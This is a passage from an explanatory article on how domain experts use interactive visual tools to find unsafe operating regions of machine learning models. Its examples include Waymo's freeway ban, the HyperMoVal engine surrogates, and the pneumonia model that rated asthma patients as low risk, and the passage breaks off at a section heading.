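# Finding Unsafe Operating Regions of a Machine Learning Model Through Interactive Exploration by Domain Experts

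## What an unsafe operating region is and how an expert looks for one

A machine learning model is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, into an output, such as a label or a score. Developers usually judge a model by its average performance on a large set of test examples, but that average can be good even when the model fails badly on one kind of input. An operating region is a set of inputs or conditions under which people use the model, such as night scenes or patients over 80. A region is unsafe when the expected harm or error there exceeds what is acceptable for the application. Domain experts, meaning people who know the application whether or not they know machine learning, can help find such regions. They usually do this through visual analytics, in which a person reasons using interactive displays linked to computation.

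Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in US cities, are a current example of a system with a good average safety record and an unsafe operating region. They had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), put the reduction at 68% for crashes that people normally report to the police.

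But on November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a stretch of US Route 101 that was closed for construction, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

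The two findings are compatible because the 82% covers only surface streets. Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison, saying it has driven too few miles on them, so the average never included the bad region. Even on surface streets, the reduction in injury crashes varied by city, from 90% in San Francisco to 65% in Los Angeles. It also varied by crash type, from 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections to 48% for front-to-rear collisions.

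A count of freeway crashes would have missed the November incidents too, since Waymo says none of them ended in a collision. The department acted on what could happen. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, its spokesman cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where workers and equipment are present. The cars were still entering these zones half a year after the problem was identified. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and fixes, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars over a software fault that could send them into a closed freeway construction zone, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

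A system's operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which it is meant to work. Waymo's included freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). After the ban, Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all five. Such a domain is a coarse description, and an unsafe region can be a small pocket inside it, such as a lane that a road crew has closed. Problems can also occur at the domain's edge. In Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a Miami passenger describes a car that reached the limit of its permitted area, braked hard and blocked a highway on-ramp.

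### A definition and a worked example

Let A be an operating region and P(A) its share of use, which is the probability that the next input lies in A. Let C be the cost of the model's output on an input: zero if the output does no harm, and larger the more harm it does. The expected cost given that the input lies in A, written E[C | A], is the average cost over many inputs from the region. A is unsafe when

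E[C | A] > t,

where t is a threshold that the people responsible for the application set according to how severe the possible harm is. In the simplest version C is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. E[C | A] is then just the error rate in the region, and severity enters only through t: a shop can live with a rate of bad recommendations that nobody would accept from a braking system. Analysts can instead write severity into C by giving worse errors a higher cost. If they do, they should not also lower t on account of the same harm, or they count it twice.

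The average over all use is

E[C] = P(A) × E[C | A] + (1 − P(A)) × E[C | not A].

When P(A) is small, the first term hardly moves the total, however bad the region is.

Suppose a model classifies pipeline welds as sound or cracked from photographs. It is right on 97% of 10,000 photographs, but on only 70% of the 200 that inspectors took in the rain.

| | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
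| Rain | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All others | 9,800 | 240 | 2.45% |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

The rainy photographs are 2% of the cases but account for 20% of the errors. An inspector who works in the rain faces an error rate twelve times that of a colleague who works in dry weather. This difference has little effect on overall accuracy. Lowering the error rate on rainy photographs to that of the others would raise accuracy from 97% to about 97.5%. If the model got every rainy photograph wrong, accuracy would still be 95.6%.

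P(A) affects how much the region adds to the total harm and how many examples are available for studying it. It does not affect whether the region is unsafe, because the people inside it bear the full risk however few they are.

A region is unreliable if the model is often wrong there, and unsafe if the expected harm from its errors is more than the user can tolerate. A region can be one without the other. Suppose all 60 errors in the 200 rain photographs are false alarms, in which the model marks streaks of water as cracks and an inspector walks back for a second look. If each false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.30 units per photograph. Now suppose the model makes only two errors in 100 photographs of welds beside a high-pressure valve, but both are missed cracks, which count as 1,000 units each. The error rate is 2%, better than the model's average, but the expected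 harm is 20 units per photograph. If the pipeline company can tolerate 1 unit per photograph, the valve welds are an unsafe region and the rain is not. The rain would be unsafe too if its 60 errors were missed cracks, because the expected harm would then be 300 units per photograph.

In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) built a version of this weighing into a free Google program for probing models. The user enters a cost ratio, which states how bad false alarms and misses are relative to each other, and the program looks for the best cut-off, the score at which the model should start to answer "yes". At a ratio of 1, it picks the cut-off with the highest accuracy. Their example is a cancer screening test, where a false alarm is preferable to a missed tumour.

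### Four ways of looking

The What-If Tool is also a convenient example of how people look for regions because it treats the model as a black box, so the user sees only the inputs and outputs. In the tool's demonstration, a neural network and a simpler linear model use US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year.

The simplest way to look for an unsafe region is to filter examples by a property. The expert selects the rainy photographs, or the women over 60, and checks the error rate. The examples in a dataset that fall inside one region form a slice. Filtering depends on metadata, a table that records each example's semantic dimensions, which are properties people can name, such as distance, weather or age. The What-If Tool breaks performance down by one property or by a combination of two. Wexler and colleagues cite work by Buolamwini and Gebru, who found that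 three commercial image classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, whom a breakdown by sex alone would have grouped with other women. For tables of numbers, software can also propose weak slices by itself, for instance with a decision tree that splits the data where errors are concentrated. Images and audio are harder, as *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes, because a photograph, for example, does not come with a column recording whether it was raining.

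An expert can also plot the model's score against one input. The program varies that input across its range (using ten evenly spaced values in the What-If Tool) and holds the rest of the example fixed. In the census demonstration, the linear model's score rose steadily with a person's capital gains. In the neural network, small gains pointed to a low income, while large gains or none were compatible with a high one. About 90% of the people in the data had a capital gain of zero, and the rest ranged up to 100,000, which partly explains why the network treated zero as a special case. Varying two inputs produces a coloured plane, which is a cross-section of the space of possible inputs. It is accurate only for the values at which the other inputs are fixed. If a model has 20 inputs, someone has to choose which two to plot and what values to give the other 18, and an unsafe region can easily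 lie outside that cross-section.

When there is no metadata, an embedding map may help. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an example, and similar examples have similar lists. A program reduces each list to two coordinates and draws every photograph as a dot. If the expert colours the errors red, a region that nobody has named may appear as a red patch, and opening the photographs in it may show what they have in common. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a related display called OoDAnalyzer, which finds test examples that the training data cover poorly and shows them in context in a grid, so that people can work out why they are there.

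Maps of this kind are easy to misread. The axes of an ordinary chart stand for quantities in the data, but on many embedding maps "left" and "up" mean nothing in particular, and two dots may sit side by side only because the map compresses many dimensions into two. *Model Literacy* (2026) warns that people may need to know how a model works before they can interpret patterns in a picture of its output. A red patch is only a reason to open the photographs.

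The most direct operation is to edit an input and run the model again. In the census demonstration, Wexler and colleagues raised one person's capital gain from 3,411 to 20,000, and the neural network's score for a high income rose from 0.336 to 0.991. The tool can also search the dataset for the most similar example with the opposite prediction. For the same person, it returned somebody slightly younger who worked longer hours and had no capital gain. The model therefore predicted a high income both when the person's gain was much larger and for a similar person with no gain, which fits the odd curve in the plot. However, edits can create inputs that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and a failure on those may not matter.

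These operations work best together. With linked brushing, the expert selects points in one plot and the same examples are highlighted in all the others. For example, the expert might select a patch on the map and see in a chart of dates that most of its examples are from November. But more linking is not always better. An early version of the What-If Tool rearranged all the data points whenever a user moved the cut-off score, and the designers removed this feature because users found the constant movement confusing.

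People concerned with AI safety were interested in such displays before this tool existed. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) listed visualization and the interpretability of black boxes as topics in the monitoring of AI systems. It also observed that an interactive report lets people see more detail where they need it.

### From a suspicion to a report

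Exploration is a loop. In the weld example, before anyone knows about the rain, the inspector looks at the embedding map, sees a patch of red, opens a dozen photographs and notices shiny streaks across the metal. The streaks suggest a hypothesis, which is a statement that the model does worse on a described group of inputs. Here, the hypothesis is that the model makes more errors on photographs from rainy days.

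The inspector next selects the rain slice, which must contain every rainy photograph, including the ones that the model got right. An easy mistake is to draw a line around the red patch and use that as the slice. Its error rate will be close to 100%, because the inspector chose the points for being errors. The inspector therefore has to identify the rainy photographs without using the errors, from a column in the metadata, the weather records for that day and place, or a colleague who sorts the photographs without seeing the model's answers.

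To test the hypothesis, the inspector compares the error rate in the slice with the rate elsewhere. The inspector should use held-out data, which nobody used to train the model or form the hypothesis, and a statistical test should show that chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A real gap may still have another cause, for example if the crew in the wettest district also has the oldest camera. To check, the inspector can filter the rainy photographs by camera, or pour water over a dry weld and photograph it again with the same camera. If the model's output does not change when the weld is wet, the inspector needs a new hypothesis.

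The final report should let someone else find the same region. "The model is bad in rain" is too vague, because a reader can't tell whether drizzle counts, or a wet weld under a clear sky. The report should state the condition, the number of examples, the error rates inside and outside the region, the kind of error, and its practical consequences.

In this loop, a computer analyzes the data before the expert looks at it, because nobody can study 10,000 photographs one by one. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, quotes a guideline by the visualization researcher Keim with the same order: "Analyze first, show the important, zoom, filter and analyze further, details on demand."

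Most published systems serve a somewhat different loop, in which the user goes on to change the model. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026) examined 118 workflows and found that 95 of them display model evaluation results. The steps that followed were mostly developers' work. People adjusted training settings in 39 workflows, modified the model's input features in 28, selected samples in 25 and edited data in 20. A doctor or a weld inspector often can't do any of this, so the result of their exploration is the finding itself.

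### What the expert adds

Someone has to recognise what a patch on a map contains before they can name it. In July 2026 the head of the US road safety regulator wrote to self-driving car companies about vehicles that had driven into emergency scenes. The letter, quoted in Claims Journal, mentions flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones as basic safety conditions that vehicles had failed to recognise or respond to. Each of these is a semantic dimension that a tester can use to filter recordings or can stage on a closed track. Names also matter later, when a company has to argue that its system is safe. Houben and colleagues value visual analytics partly because it lets people build that argument from steps that humans can understand.

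Experts also know which results are plausible, so they can notice problems that a stranger would miss. Wexler and colleagues describe a researcher who loaded 2,000 test examples for a model already in production and saw that the curve for one input was completely flat. The researcher expected that input to matter a great deal, checked the code and found a bug that kept it from reaching the model in live use. In another case, a software engineer compared two models that predict a health measurement from an earlier one. The first model's predictions were almost always higher than the second's, and in its training data the later value nearly always exceeded the earlier one, which the engineer had not expected. The code had swapped the first and last measurements, so the model was predicting the earlier value from the later one. The error figures still looked reasonable because the training and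 test data had both been swapped.

Each bug affected the whole model, so neither was strictly an unsafe region, but both show how much a display's usefulness depends on what the viewer expects to see. Judging harm also depends on the viewer's knowledge. A program can count misses and false alarms, but only someone who knows pipelines can say that a missed crack beside the valve is a thousand times worse than a wasted walk to check a false alarm, and that number can change how the regions rank.

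However, an expert in the application may not know how to read the display. Domain experts are a large part of the intended audience for visual analytics. Of the 259 papers that Yuan and colleagues surveyed, 144 dealt with understanding a model's output after the model was built, and such methods are usually meant for the model's users rather than its developers. But *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* observes that performance graphs typically take machine learning expertise to understand fully. A more basic obstacle for the What-If Tool was that users first needed a trained model and a dataset. Its developers had hoped to reach journalists, activists and civil society groups, but the audience turned out to be students, data scientists, product managers and engineers. Some of those users asked for the tool to find the weak subsets automatically.

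## Engine models checked against physics

Most designers of car engines know little about machine learning, but they know how an engine behaves, so they can judge a model's predictions even where they have no data to compare them with. They need learned models for speed. Engineers test an engine control unit, the computer that manages a running engine, by taking it through a simulated drive in which the simulated engine has to respond in real time. A physical simulation of the gas flow is far too slow for this, even when simplified to one dimension. Manufacturers therefore run the simulation in advance for a sample of settings and train a regression model on the results to predict a number such as torque. Engineers call this fast substitute for the simulation a surrogate model.

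The samples are sparse. A thousand runs over six inputs give about the same coverage as a grid with three values per input, which has 3⁶ = 729 points. The surrogate has to interpolate between the samples and extrapolate beyond them, so it may smooth over a sudden jump in torque or predict a trend that no engine would follow. Some samples may also be wrong, because a simulation can fail to converge and leave an implausible value in the data. If the surrogate is badly wrong at low speeds, engineers may tune the control unit to behavior the real engine doesn't have, so low speeds can be an unsafe region.

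### Looking for implausible physics

*HyperMoVal* (Piringer, Berger and Krasser, 2010) presents a program for checking surrogate models. Users can compare predictions with known results, analyse regions where the model fits badly, judge whether its behaviour is physically plausible even outside the validation data, and compare several models. Piringer's doctoral thesis, *Large Data Scalability in Interactive Visual Analysis* (2011), describes the program in detail.

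The engineer chooses a focal point, which fixes a value for every input and for the output. HyperMoVal then draws a matrix of cross-sections through that point, with one plot for each pair of inputs and a bottom row that plots the output against each input. It adds the known simulation results as dots, sized by how far the prediction is from the known result. A group of large dots marks a region of bad fit, and clicking one of them moves the focal point there.

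A dot is only strictly comparable with a curve if it lies in the same cross-section, and few do. HyperMoVal therefore gives each known result P a relevance

r(P) = 1 − max |Pᵢ − Fᵢ| / Sᵢ,

where F is the focal point, Sᵢ is the displayed range of dimension i, and the maximum covers the dimensions that the plot does not show. Dots fade as their relevance falls, and disappear at a threshold that the user sets. At a threshold of 0.9, a dot must lie within 10% of the range in every hidden dimension. If 1,000 runs are spread evenly over six inputs, fewer than two on average will be that close in the four hidden inputs. Much of a plot therefore shows the surrogate's behaviour with no data beside it.

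Piringer's worked example uses 400 simulation runs of a real car engine to build a surrogate for torque. The first version had only engine speed and load as inputs. The engineer noticed an outlier in the cross-sections, recognised it as a run that had not converged, and removed it. Adding intake air pressure as an input greatly improved the model, but some large errors remained. The engineer selected the runs with errors above 5 newton metres, and linked brushing showed that the main problem was a jump in torque at low speed and low load. The surrogate's curve was not steep enough to follow the jump. Intake pressure hardly varied in that region, so it probably gave the model little information there.

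The engineer then tried two candidates for a fourth input. Torque4a used intake temperature, and Torque4b used fuel flow. The two models had similar error statistics. To compare them outside the training data, the engineer extended the speed axis to 0–6,000 revolutions per minute and drew a curve for every 10% of load. At low speeds, Torque4b predicted that torque would fall as load rose, which is implausible whatever the other inputs are. At high speeds, it was also too sensitive to load. The engineer chose Torque4a.

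Error statistics could not have settled this choice, because there were no runs in the extended range from which to calculate an error. The choice required someone who knew whether torque should rise or fall. The example shows the need for that knowledge more clearly than it shows that Torque4a was right. The engineer used the same 400 runs for training and validation, so the error statistics may make both models look more accurate than they are. Piringer also reports no new simulations in the extended range, so Torque4a's plausible curve could still be wrong there.

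Three experts from AVL, a company that supplies engine development tools, helped to evaluate the program. They said that engineers could validate a model in detail about ten times faster than with their previous software, where each step took several minutes of coding. They based this estimate on experience, and they were not neutral, since AVL sells the program and they train its customers. They also objected that most engineers were unfamiliar with interactive displays and might need several days to get used to linked views.

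### Exploring around a focal point

HyperMoVal is an example of visual parameter space analysis. *Visual Parameter Space Analysis* (Sedlmair, Heinzl and colleagues, 2014) defines parameter space analysis as systematically varying a model's inputs, generating the output for each combination and investigating how the inputs and outputs are related. The visual kind does this with interactive displays. Some tools start with an overview of all the runs and let the user examine individual runs from there. Others start with one run and let the user move outward to others, which the paper calls local-to-global navigation.

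In *Uncertainty-Aware Exploration of Continuous Parameter Spaces Using Multivariate Prediction*, Berger, Piringer and colleagues (2011) built a program that lets an engineer explore around a focal point F. The engineer drags F through plots of the inputs, or clicks on a known run to move F there. After every move, surrogate models immediately predict all the outputs at the new position, so the engineer can watch torque and fuel consumption change without waiting for a simulation.

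A single prediction doesn't show which direction to explore next, so the program also samples points around F. In star sampling, it varies one input at a time in steps of size s, up to a distance r on either side, where both are fractions of the input's range. This gives 2r/s points per input, or n(2r/s) for n inputs. With six inputs, a radius of 0.2 and a step of 0.05, that is 6 × 8 = 48 points. The program draws them as coloured trails in the output plots, and a long trail means that the output is sensitive to that input. The plots become cluttered as the number of inputs grows. Star sampling also never changes two inputs at once, so it misses interactions, which are effects that depend on a combination of inputs.

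Stochastic sampling avoids both problems. The program spreads a chosen number of points evenly inside an n-dimensional sphere of radius r around F, so that several inputs change together. However, the user can no longer easily tell which change affected the output. To partly address this, the program gives each point the colour of the input that changed most.

The program can also work backwards from outputs to inputs. For each output k, it finds the connected area around F in which the prediction stays within a tolerance ε of its value at F:

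|fₖ(Φ) − fₖ(F)| < ε for every point Φ in the area.

The program draws this area in a plot of two inputs, with the others fixed at F. Where the area is narrow, a small change in that direction alters the output by ε. A closed shape indicates a peak or a trough nearby. The user can overlay the areas for about five outputs before the plot becomes too complex. Users found it distracting when large areas changed shape with every move, so the program now draws them only within a fixed distance of F, which Berger and colleagues call a "spyhole".

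Box plots show how uncertain each prediction is. One type of predictor averages the results of the k nearest known runs, and its box plot shows how much those results differ. For a regression model, the box plot shows the current prediction plus the model's errors at nearby known runs. A wide box means the prediction is unreliable, and an off-centre box means the model tends to predict too high or too low there. However, the k nearest runs can be far away, so in an empty part of the space the box may be narrow because the model was accurate somewhere else. The user can notice this by checking how many known runs surround F in the input plots.

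### What the turbocharged engine showed

Berger and colleagues demonstrated the program on a real turbocharged engine, using 1,000 simulation runs with six inputs. Two of the inputs, load and engine speed, vary during driving. The engineer can choose the other four: the position of the turbine vanes, the opening times of the intake and exhaust valves, and the start of fuel injection. The aim was high torque and low fuel consumption at cruising speed, with little combustion noise.

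The engineer started from a known good run near 20% load and 2,000 revolutions per minute. Star sampling showed that changing the start of injection would improve both torque and fuel consumption. The ε-areas then showed that changing the intake valve and injection timing together would save another 1.4% of fuel at the same torque, but increase noise by 0.3%. The final design used 4.3% less fuel than the starting run, while torque and noise were only 0.3% worse. The box plots suggested that the fuel and noise predictions were reliable and that the torque prediction was slightly too low. Finally, the engineer checked how the outputs changed with load and speed, and found the gradients plausible for this engine.

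The 4.3% is a prediction. The engineer planned to confirm it with new simulations, but Berger and colleagues do not report the results. Confirmation matters because a search for the best design can select one that performs worse than the surrogate predicts.

Berger and colleagues also interviewed five engine experts who had tried the program. The experts found the guides very helpful for reaching interesting points quickly, and said the uncertainty display helped justify expensive extra simulations. One preferred star sampling because its regular pattern was easier to read. The study did not measure whether engineers found more errors or better designs with the program than with their usual mix of automated methods and trial and error. It also did not test whether the box plots matched the real errors on held-out data. Such omissions were normal for the field. Sedlmair and colleagues reviewed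 21 such applications and found that most papers evaluated them with usage scenarios, which explain how someone could analyse the data but not how users did.

### Forty-five views of ten billion points

Even a perfect display can show only a small part of a space with many inputs. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, so there are 45 pairwise cross-sections through a focal point F. A grid with ten levels per input has ten billion points. The 45 cross-sections together contain 3,736 of these points, or about one in 2.7 million. They are F itself, 90 points that differ from it in one input, and 3,645 that differ in two.

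The cross-sections miss every point that differs from F in three or more inputs. Suppose a surrogate overestimates torque only when speed is low, load is high and the intake air is hot, and the engineer has placed F at high speed, low load and cool air. Each plot varies two of these inputs and holds the third at its value in F, so none of them shows the bad region. If the engineer moves F to hot air, the region appears in the plot of speed against load.

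In general, a region that depends on k conditions is visible only if F meets at least k − 2 of them. The table gives the chance that a randomly placed F meets that many, if each condition covers 20% of a different input's range.

| Conditions | Share of the space | Chance that cross-sections through F reach the region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.008% |

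Moving F therefore helps a lot when a region depends on a few inputs. With five conditions, trying twelve random positions of F gives about an even chance of reaching the region, although the engineer would have to look at 540 plots. HyperMoVal can draw a family of curves for several values of a third input, so the engineer can see some three-way interactions without moving F. After reaching a region, the engineer still has to recognise that the prediction is wrong.

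Engineers can do better than random placement by moving F to runs with large errors, or to combinations they expect to be difficult, such as hot air at low speed. A record of where they have already looked would also help, and Sedlmair and colleagues suggest that tools should keep one. Without exhaustive verification, which researchers have managed for an aircraft collision avoidance network, a search that finds no unsafe region does not show that the whole space is safe.

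### Newer surrogates

Piringer noted that engine surrogates rarely had more than ten inputs, but many surrogates from 2025 and 2026 take the whole shape of a car and predict the air pressure at every point on its surface. A car's shape has no short list of inputs to plot in pairs, so an operating region for these surrogates is more likely to be a type of vehicle.

Errors in these regions can be very large. *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026) tested surrogates on vehicles from other datasets. One model, Transolver, had a relative pressure error of 0.042 on the kind of car in its training data, 0.733 on sport utility vehicles, and 1.020 on a more varied set of road cars. Predicting zero pressure everywhere would give an error of 1. The datasets also differed in simulation software and flow conditions, so car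 shape may not be the only cause.

Ideally, a surrogate's uncertainty would rise in such cases. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, trained models on cars with sloping fastback rears and tested them on other body styles. A standard model's average drag error was 4.4% on fastbacks but 9.7% on estate cars. One of their three methods for estimating uncertainty responded most strongly around the changed rear of the estates. But Tangsali and colleagues warn that an unfamiliar input does not always produce high uncertainty. For example, one method measures disagreement among separately trained networks, which may all make the same mistake. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) uses a different approach, building intervals that contain the true value at a chosen rate.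 That guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and cars with a new body style may not.

*Citrine Informatics* (2026), a materials software company's paper about its own platform, reports that predicted uncertainty often stays misleadingly small outside the data. It recommends writing experts' knowledge down as constraints, so that an automated search avoids regions they would dismiss. An engineer could similarly write the finding about Torque4b as a constraint, which a program can then test by checking at millions of points whether predicted torque ever falls as load rises.

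Other work builds a check into the search. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) uses a validity signal that drops as inputs move away from the training data, and accepts a design only if the surrogate is trustworthy in all the conditions the design reaches during its manoeuvres. This automates part of what Berger's engineer did by looking at box plots, but it depends on the signal being accurate. Interactive tools have also continued to develop. *Seeing the Many* (2025), for instance, lets users choose a feature of the output and explore which input settings produce it.

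Any such check can go out of date. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment* (2026) argues that trust in a surrogate holds only for a particular model, task and use, and that retraining voids it. For example, when Nerrise and colleagues retrained Transolver on ten simulations from the varied set of road cars, its error on those cars fell from 1.020 to 0.197, but its error on the original cars rose from 0.042 to 0.350.

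## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Its models predicted each patient's probability of death, so doctors could admit people at high risk and treat the rest at home. Admitting everyone would be expensive, and also unsafe, because hospitals are dangerous for patients with weak immune systems.

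*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project chose a model. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.) But the project was also testing a method that learns readable rules, and one rule predicted that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

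The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average. A hospital that relied on the prediction would send asthma patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

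The researchers rejected the neural networks because nobody could see what else the networks had learned. They could have fixed the asthma problem, perhaps by removing that input and retraining, but similar problems might have remained. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a weight that a person could find and change.

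Testing on held-out data would not have exposed this unsafe region. The held-out patients had been treated at the same hospitals, so the predictions for those with asthma would have matched their outcomes. The predictions would cause harm only once hospitals used them to decide who received care. The data supported this dangerous prediction, unlike that of Torque4b, the engine model that produced an implausible torque curve where it had no data. Recognising the danger took somebody who knew how hospitals treat asthma.

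### One curve per input

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a method that is both accurate and readable. The data cover 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. The patients were inpatients at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988, according to *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, 2023). Each patient has 46 inputs, including age, heart rate, blood tests and X-ray findings.

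The method is a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of dying (the log-odds). β₀ is a baseline shared by all patients. Each fⱼ is a curve that the program learns for one input. The curve can take any shape, whereas in logistic regression it would be a straight line. The last sum has one term for each chosen pair of inputs, and the program draws each of these terms as a heat map. The pneumonia model uses ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, for 56 terms in all.

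This model had an AUC of 0.857 on 4,352 held-out patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The neural networks of the 1990s had an AUC about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same data, so the readable model performed roughly as well as they did.

To read a curve, a doctor finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reads the curve's height there. A height above zero raises the predicted risk and a height below zero lowers it, relative to the average across the training patients, which is set to zero. The age curve is flat at −0.27 from 18 to 50, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. Error bars show how much the curve varied when the program trained it on 100 resampled versions of the data. Unlike the engine cross-sections, a curve in an additive model keeps its shape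 whatever values the other inputs have, so the doctor can check it once without moving a focal point, unless the input also appears in a heat map.

The heights are in log-odds, so their effect on the probability depends on the patient's other contributions. The 10.86% death rate corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.1086 / 0.8914) = −2.105. For an 86-year-old whose other contributions cancel out, the total is −2.105 + 0.35 = −1.755, and

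p = 1 / (1 + e^1.755) = 14.7%.

Age therefore adds about four percentage points. For a patient whose risk is already 50%, the same +0.35 raises it by almost nine points, to 58.7%.

Asthma has only two values, so its "curve" is two levels, and the level for patients with asthma is lower. This pattern is visible in one small plot, but it might have been hidden in the weights of a neural network.

### Other curves that looked wrong

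Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspected the same cause as with asthma, since these patients may seek help earlier and receive more aggressive care. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either pattern.

Interpreting the heart rate curve required knowing how hospitals record data. The model predicted high risk for very slow and very fast heart rates but barely distinguished between rates from 40 to 120. The dataset contained no recorded rates in that range. For 91% of patients, the rate was recorded as 0, meaning staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. Zero also marked a missing value for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, and it lowered the predicted risk. Doctors probably don't order the test for people who look healthy, so a missing value carries information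 about the doctor's impression.

The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86, and a drop above 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement at around 65 may have changed patients' activity or health insurance, and that doctors may treat people over 85 differently. They think the drop above 100 is probably an artefact, because the data include few patients over 95 and the error bars are wide enough to fit a flat line. They warn against reading any of the curves as cause and effect. If a modeller adds or removes an input and retrains, the curves for the other inputs can change shape.

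People can easily think of an explanation for a bump in a curve, and doctors did so in a later hospital study. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) built an additive model to predict which patients at a German hospital would return to intensive care within three days. Two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected 85 terms in four hours, found problems in 33 and removed 18. Five of the removed terms were curves for a blood-clotting test. The team had noticed from the histograms that the hospital changed its measurement procedure in 2019, so the curves no longer applied.

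But the team also tended to construct explanations without clear evidence. When a curve was hard to interpret, they were more inclined to trust that the algorithm had found something useful. They removed all five heat maps as uninterpretable, although these were the model's five most important terms by its importance measure. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would often have made different choices. The removals barely lowered the AUC, which was 0.680 for the final model and 0.681 for a model with all 80 single-input curves.

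Four hours is feasible for 85 terms, but Caruana and colleagues also trained a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000. They recommend showing experts the most important terms first. How importance is measured matters for finding unsafe regions, because a term that greatly changes the predicted risk of a few patients has a small average effect. One measure Caruana and colleagues suggest, the largest contribution a term can make for any patient, would rank such a term higher.

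### Redrawing a curve

Caruana and colleagues proposed repairing the asthma term by setting it to zero or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets people make such edits without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, level it with a neighbouring part, or set it to zero. Another tool makes the selected part rise or fall steadily while changing it as little as possible. The program then recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients and for those the edit affects. It also shows which other characteristics the affected patients share, and keeps a history of edits that users can annotate and reverse.

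Wang's team used the program on the pneumonia model with a physician. They set the asthma effect to zero and smoothed the jump in risk around age 86. They also raised the curve for people over 100 to the level of slightly younger patients, because wrongly rating them as low risk could deprive them of care. In a sample of 5,000 patients, this last edit affected 28 people and turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The program also showed that the people affected were disproportionately women, who live longer on average. However, the sample came from the training data, not from held-out patients.

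A second model predicted which children would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its risk curve dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors were delaying treatment to see whether fever medicine worked, and flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate how sick these children were. The physician also raised the risk for very low blood pressure readings, even though many were probably measurement errors, because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that they would make different edits for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms are the greater danger.

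To evaluate the program, Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The participants rated its ease of use 6.14 out of 7 on average, and all seven gave it the top score for enjoyment. They had all built additive models at work, so the ratings do not show whether doctors could use the program without help. The study also did not measure whether the edits made the model safer.

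The participants also disagreed about what to edit. In the loan model, people with almost no debt had a lower predicted chance of repaying than people with a little more. Five participants thought this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of them still raised the predicted chance for people with almost no debt, one because they thought a model should not penalize people for having no debt. One participant preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern, and another worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted.

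### Does an edit fix anything?

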